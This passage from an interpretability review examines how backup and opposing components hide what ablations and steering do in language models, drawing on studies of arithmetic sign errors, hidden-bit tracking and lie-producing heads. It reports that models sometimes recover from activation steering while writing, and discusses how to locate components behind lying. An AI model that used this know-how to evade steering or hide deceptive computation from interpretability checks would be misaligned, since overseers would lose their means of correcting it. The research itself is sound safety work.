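A negative slope $\gamma_r$ means that the unit contributes more as the core signal weakens. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. This proportion may not be typical of other units, because the researchers chose units whose output weights favour or suppress words about truth and falsity. But a straight-line relationship between a unit's contribution and the core signal is hard to reconcile with a backup that stays off until the signal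 disappears.

Their scale also shows what a standard ablation can do. Suppose a core neuron's activation is 6 for a true statement and 4 for its false counterpart. With $m$ the midpoint and $\Delta$ the counterpart's activation minus the statement's own, setting the neuron to $v$ gives

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Zeroing the neuron gives 2 × 5 / (−2) = −5 for the true statement, far past the value for a false one. For the false statement it gives +5, which makes the signal for "false" five times as strong. So zeroing this neuron doesn't remove its information about truth, and some of the "compensation" that follows may be a response to an extreme input.

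Backup heads and opposing heads can also change together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, one after another, and found that the net response from backup heads grew while other heads' suppression of copied tokens fell almost to zero. Either change would make the retrieval heads look less important than they are.

### Sign errors in mathematics

Agarwal and colleagues give the most detailed account of how compensation affects attempts to control a located behaviour. They studied honest mistakes in calculations, not deception, and nothing in the prompts rewarded or requested a wrong answer. These mistakes are a much clearer target than a lie because the error is one token, the correct token is certain, there are only two candidates, and the researchers know exactly where the error occurs in the model's text.

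In one example, Qwen-2.5-72B wrote a minus where the procedure called for a plus while computing the determinant of a 4×4 matrix. It did the remaining arithmetic correctly and answered 323 instead of 83. The researchers collected such errors, and matching correct solutions, from five models on determinants and integration by parts. They replayed each solution up to the sign and measured the written sign's lead, which is its score minus the score of the other sign.

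The lead peaked in the last quarter of the network in 70% to 100% of errors, depending on the model and task. The lead for most correct signs also peaked there, so these layers write both correct and wrong signs. Their roles differed between models. In Qwen, layers 75 and 78 pushed towards minus whichever sign the model was writing, while layer 77 counteracted them when the model wrote plus. In Llama-3.3-70B, layer 79 strengthened whichever sign was already ahead.

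This opposition within Qwen also explains why patching failed there. Copying the average activation from correct solutions into layers 75 and 78 fixed almost no errors, because those layers push towards minus in correct solutions too. In Llama, a similar patch at layer 79 seemed to fix 27 of 189 errors. But when the researchers used only correct solutions with the same written sign, the average effect reversed, so most of the apparent fixes had come from the mix of signs in the source runs.

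They then removed the sign-related part of late MLP outputs, from one layer at a time and from five layers together. Separately, they steered two late layers away from minus at three times the strength needed to cancel that part. For held-out errors, the table's ablation columns show the average change in the lead on determinants, and its steering columns show how many wrongly written minuses flipped to plus.

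| Model | Best single layer | Five layers | Random sets of five | Steering, determinants | Steering, integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | −1.79 | −4.25 | −0.67 | 42 of 121 | 13 of 14 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | −0.46 | −2.52 | −0.42 | 6 of 25 | 10 of 25 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.52 | −1.24 | +0.49 | 17 of 41 | 15 of 28 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | −0.15 | −0.32 | −0.23 | 39 of 114 | 39 of 56 |
| Phi-4-14B | −0.21 | −0.19 | −2.70 | 5 of 122 | 3 of 68 |

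In Qwen, testing layers one at a time would have missed most of the effect. Removing the five layers together lowered the lead more than five times as much as removing the single layer with the largest effect. In Llama, removing single layers mattered, but removing them together had more than twice the effect.

The 13 of 14 result in Llama is the best of ten and comes from a small sample, but disturbance alone doesn't explain it, since a random direction of the same size flipped only 1 of 923 minus errors across the whole steering experiment. However, the steering direction represents the minus sign rather than the error. The same steering broke 131 of 138 determinant solutions in which Llama had correctly written a minus, and none of the 72 with a correct plus. An intervention that stops lies could similarly work by removing something that honest answers need.

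Phi-4 was the exception, although its sign was localized by depth at least as well as any other model's. On determinants, the MLP blocks' total push towards the written sign came from fifteen layers, and the two steered layers supplied 19% of it. Replacing the outputs of all fifteen with averages lowered the lead by only 1.34, compared with a median lead of 17.8. Averages keep whatever is constant across runs, so if these layers nearly always push towards minus, the averages may have preserved some of that push.

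Redundancy only partly explains Phi-4's resistance. On held-out determinants, steering lowered its lead by about 9 points on average, more than in any other model, but the lead was usually too large for this to change the answer. Mistral's median lead was between 0.5 and 3 points, so a much smaller reduction could change its answer. The success rate of steering therefore depends on the size of the lead as well as on how many layers write the answer. Reporting the change in the lead alongside the share of flipped answers would separate these two factors.

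Phi-4 also showed signs of opposition. On integration problems, removing the fifteen layers that contributed most increased the wrong sign's lead by 2.23 points. Steering one layer at twelve times the strength needed to cancel the sign-related part did flip 12 of 57 determinant errors.

Agarwal and colleagues fixed their predictions and pass marks before scoring the held-out data, and 23 of 29 predictions passed, including the prediction that steering would fail in Phi-4. Four of the six failures came from Gemma, where the layers they had chosen in advance were not the best ones.

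Ranking attention heads by direct contribution can select heads whose removal has little effect and miss heads whose removal matters. One head in layer 36 of Phi-4 had the largest direct contribution of any head in the five models, larger than any single MLP layer's, but removing it had almost no effect when the researchers repeated the test. In Gemma, heads in layer 60 had no direct contribution, yet removing them changed the lead on integration problems, apparently through later MLP blocks.

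### One connection or four

Shih and colleagues' fine-tuned models show that similar tasks can differ in how concentrated the computation is. In both tasks, a model tracked a hidden bit through a series of moves, and only the rule for updating the bit differed. The researchers edited the bit inside the model, then removed 38 candidate components one at a time and checked whether the next state still followed the edit.

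In the first task, the attention connection in layer 22 accounted for 94% of the effect, while the next strongest candidate reached only 15%. In the second task, the same connection was again the strongest but accounted for only 24%. This was below the 80% threshold the researchers had set for calling a single component responsible, so they looked for a set of connections. They chose four connections using two samples of data, then tested them on eight new samples.

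The table shows how much of the effect was lost when each connection was removed alone, and how much less was lost when the rest of the set was removed but that connection was kept. The score is the share of cases that followed the edited bit minus the share that followed the original. It averaged about 0.78 before any connections were removed.

| Connection | Removed alone | Loss when left out of the set |
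|---|---|---|
| Layer 22 | 0.212 | 0.346 |
| Layer 19 | 0.113 | 0.021 |
| Layer 25 | 0.078 | 0.039 |
| Layer 23 | 0.069 | 0.258 |
| All four | 0.532 | |

The connection in layer 23 had the weakest effect of the four on its own but was the second most important within the set. It probably carries the same bit as the connection in layer 22, so its role shows only when the layer 22 connection is removed.

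Removing the four components together eliminated about two thirds of the effect, a larger reduction than for 99% of 1,000 random sets of four. Restoring them brought the effect back. This is good evidence for a distributed route, but the four components don't fully explain the effect, since about a third of it remained.

### Recovery while the model writes

Compensation can also happen from one token to the next. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered five models towards topics unrelated to the question. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while steering pushed it towards body positions. It started with text about standing and sitting, then wrote that it had made a mistake and returned to probability, even though the steering continued.

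With steering, Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of trials, and the four smaller models did so in under 1%. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 trials. The measure counts only recoveries that are explicit in the output, so it would miss cases where the output drifts back to the topic without an explicit restart.

The researchers found 26 sparse-autoencoder features whose activity differed between on-topic and off-topic replies. Zeroing all of them reduced the rate of restarts by 25%, from 7.4% to 5.5%, while zeroing random features did not reduce it. These features therefore contribute to recovery but are far from the whole mechanism.

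Much of the recovery seems to be a response to the text. An unsteered model given an off-topic opening corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, more often than the steered model did with such an opening. But the text doesn't explain all of the recovery, because under continued steering, the model's output improved 2.1 times as much after its own correction as after an on-topic opening of the same length.

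This experiment did not include steering for honesty, so it is unknown whether models recover from being steered towards or away from lies. If they do, a test that scores only the first token would overstate the effect on a long reply. A weak effect on the full reply could also lead a researcher to reject components that matter.

### Testing sets of components

The basic remedy is to remove several components together. In the toy model, removing both heads stops the lie, and two further tests show how the heads are related.

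| Test | Both heads always write | Layer 12 is a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Remove both | Tells the truth | Tells the truth |
| Remove both, then restore either one | Lies | Lies |
| Remove layer 5 and hold layer 12 at its usual output | Lies | Tells the truth |

Restoring components one at a time shows which ones can support the lie on their own. Holding a component at its usual output keeps it from compensating for others, which reveals any backups.

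The set is hard to find because Llama-3.1-8B has 523,776 pairs of heads and far more sets of three or more. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) avoid most of this search by removing the components already known to matter, then measuring how much the effect of removing each remaining component has grown. This takes two evaluations per remaining component plus two shared ones. If 12 heads in Llama-3.1-8B were already known, scoring the other 1,012 would take 2,026 evaluations.

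One test of the method used GPT-2 small's name task, where earlier work had identified three main heads and eight backups. Removing the three main heads lowered the margin for the correct name only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution roughly tripled. The method ranked the backups above other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. With the main heads removed, holding the method's top eight heads at their usual outputs lowered the margin by another 0.90.

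The method needs a starting set of heads, and the choice of set affects the results. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUROC for identifying the backups fell to about 0.40. On a wider range of behaviours, the rankings correlated positively with measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12. For lying, a reasonable starting set would be heads whose outputs can produce a lie in an honest run, such as those Yang and colleagues found, because this test still works when a backup is present.

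The more components a researcher removes together, the more likely it is that general damage explains the result. Each set's effect therefore needs to be compared with the effect of random sets of the same size, and with its own effect on honest tasks. In Phi-4, random sets of five layers lowered the lead more than the chosen set did, which the researchers learned only by running 40 random sets. These controls multiply the computation, and each run takes more computation in a larger model.

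Averages can hide an effect even when the researcher tests the right set. In Mistral, removing the five layers lowered the average determinant lead by only 0.32, but it flipped 11 of 142 signs, compared with an average of 4 for random sets. Where the original lead was at least 2 points, it fell by an average of 2.73. Researchers should report how the effect is spread across prompts, how many answers flip, and how both compare with random sets.

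### When no small set exists

Failing to find a small set of components responsible for a behaviour doesn't show that the behaviour is distributed. The search may have missed a backup component, used replacement activations that still carried the signal, or counted only flipped answers when the margin between answers was too large for the intervention to overcome. Concluding that no small set exists is reasonable once joint tests have addressed these problems, if the effect still grows gradually as the set gets larger and no small group stands out from random groups on new data.

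A failure to find a single responsible component is also more convincing when the same method has found one elsewhere. The scan by Shih and colleagues found one in their first task, so its failure to find one in the second is convincing evidence that no single component is responsible there. For Phi-4, the evidence supports a narrower claim. Removing up to fifteen MLP layers, in order of their direct contribution, did not remove the preference for the wrong sign. That order tests only one of about 40 billion possible sets of fifteen layers in a 40-layer network, and direct contribution is a poor guide when components compensate.

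The conclusion also has to specify which units it covers, such as heads or directions. In the second task of Shih and colleagues, the hidden bit occupied only two dimensions of the residual stream, although the connections that used it were spread over several layers. Similarly, even if a search for lying finds no small set of heads, many heads could still read from a compact direction.
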